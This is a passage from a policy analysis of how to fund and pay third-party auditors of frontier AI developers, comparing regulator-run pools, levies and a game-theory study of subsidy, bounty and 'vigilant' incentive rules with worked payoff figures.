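In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list levies and regulator-run pools among the funding options but endorse none of them. A levy would make every developer contribute, whether or not it liked its auditor. The regulator could then assign auditors and pay them from the pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, where central payment combined with back-checks sharply reduced false reports.

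In the earlier example, the auditor would no longer lose $2 million by reporting a flaw, because the developer would have no say in its future work. Even a small penalty could then keep it from hiding a flaw. If the developer still controlled half of that work, for instance by refusing access or buying other services from the same firm, the auditor would have $1 million at stake, and getting caught would have to cost it $20 million to deter it from hiding the flaw. A pool therefore needs rules on access and other business as well as control of the fees.

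A pool does not by itself make auditors search for flaws. The regulator still has to detect careless work, and it may not want to. A flaw in a model that officials have already approved can embarrass them, and they can also depend on the companies for information. A regulator with little money might also choose the cheapest auditors.

Anthropic has said it prefers pooled or government funding, so at least one developer might accept such a system. The six signatories could set up a voluntary pool at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold. But a company could leave the pool after a bad report, and that threat would give the pool some of the reasons to be lenient that an auditor has now. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem but would require legislation.

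### Paying auditors when the government cannot judge their quality

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study what a government that pays auditors should reward when it wants to encourage good auditing but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. They use evolutionary game theory, in which companies and auditors tend to copy whatever has worked well for others rather than calculate their best response.

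An auditor can be high-quality or low-quality. High-quality auditing costs more but catches more unsafe behaviour. A company can always work safely, always cut corners, or cut corners only when its auditor is low-quality. Cutting corners helps a company get ahead of its rivals, but it risks a disaster, and the company may lose its advantage if an auditor catches it. The auditor's payoff is the government's reward minus the cost of its work.

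The figures from the constructed audit show how the reward affects quality. A high-quality auditor spends $100,000 and catches 80% of unsafe behaviour, while a low-quality one spends nothing and catches 20%. The government's reward is *g*. If every company cuts corners only when its auditor is low-quality, the average payoffs are:

| When the government pays | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
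|---|---|---|
| Always (a flat subsidy) | *g* − $100,000 | *g* |
| Only when the auditor catches unsafe behaviour | −$100,000 | 0.2*g* |
| Always, unless it discovers that the auditor missed something | *g* − $100,000 | 0.2*g* |

The last row assumes that the government discovers every miss.

Under a flat subsidy, low-quality auditors always do better, so high-quality auditing disappears. Paying only for detection also fails, however large the reward, because companies comply when their auditor is good, which leaves the auditor nothing to detect. Bova and colleagues call such payments *bounty incentives* and warn that governments could easily adopt them by mistake. They recommend the third rule, *vigilant incentives*, which with these figures makes high-quality auditing worthwhile once the reward exceeds $125,000.

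Paying only for detection can beat a flat subsidy when many companies cut corners regardless of who audits them. If all companies do, high-quality auditing becomes worthwhile at a reward of about $167,000. If half do and the other half adapt to their auditor, the reward has to exceed $500,000. If no more than a quarter do, no reward is large enough.

Vigilant incentives also have a weakness. If every company always worked safely, a low-quality auditor would have no unsafe work to miss and would collect the full reward for no work. Careful auditors would be at a disadvantage, and companies could start working unsafely again.

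The rule also depends on discovering misses. If only one in ten is discovered, a low-quality auditor keeps its reward 92% of the time, and the government has to offer more than $1.25 million to make high-quality work worthwhile. It would owe that sum for almost every audit, so it would probably do better to spend some of the money on second teams and planted flaws, which expose more misses.
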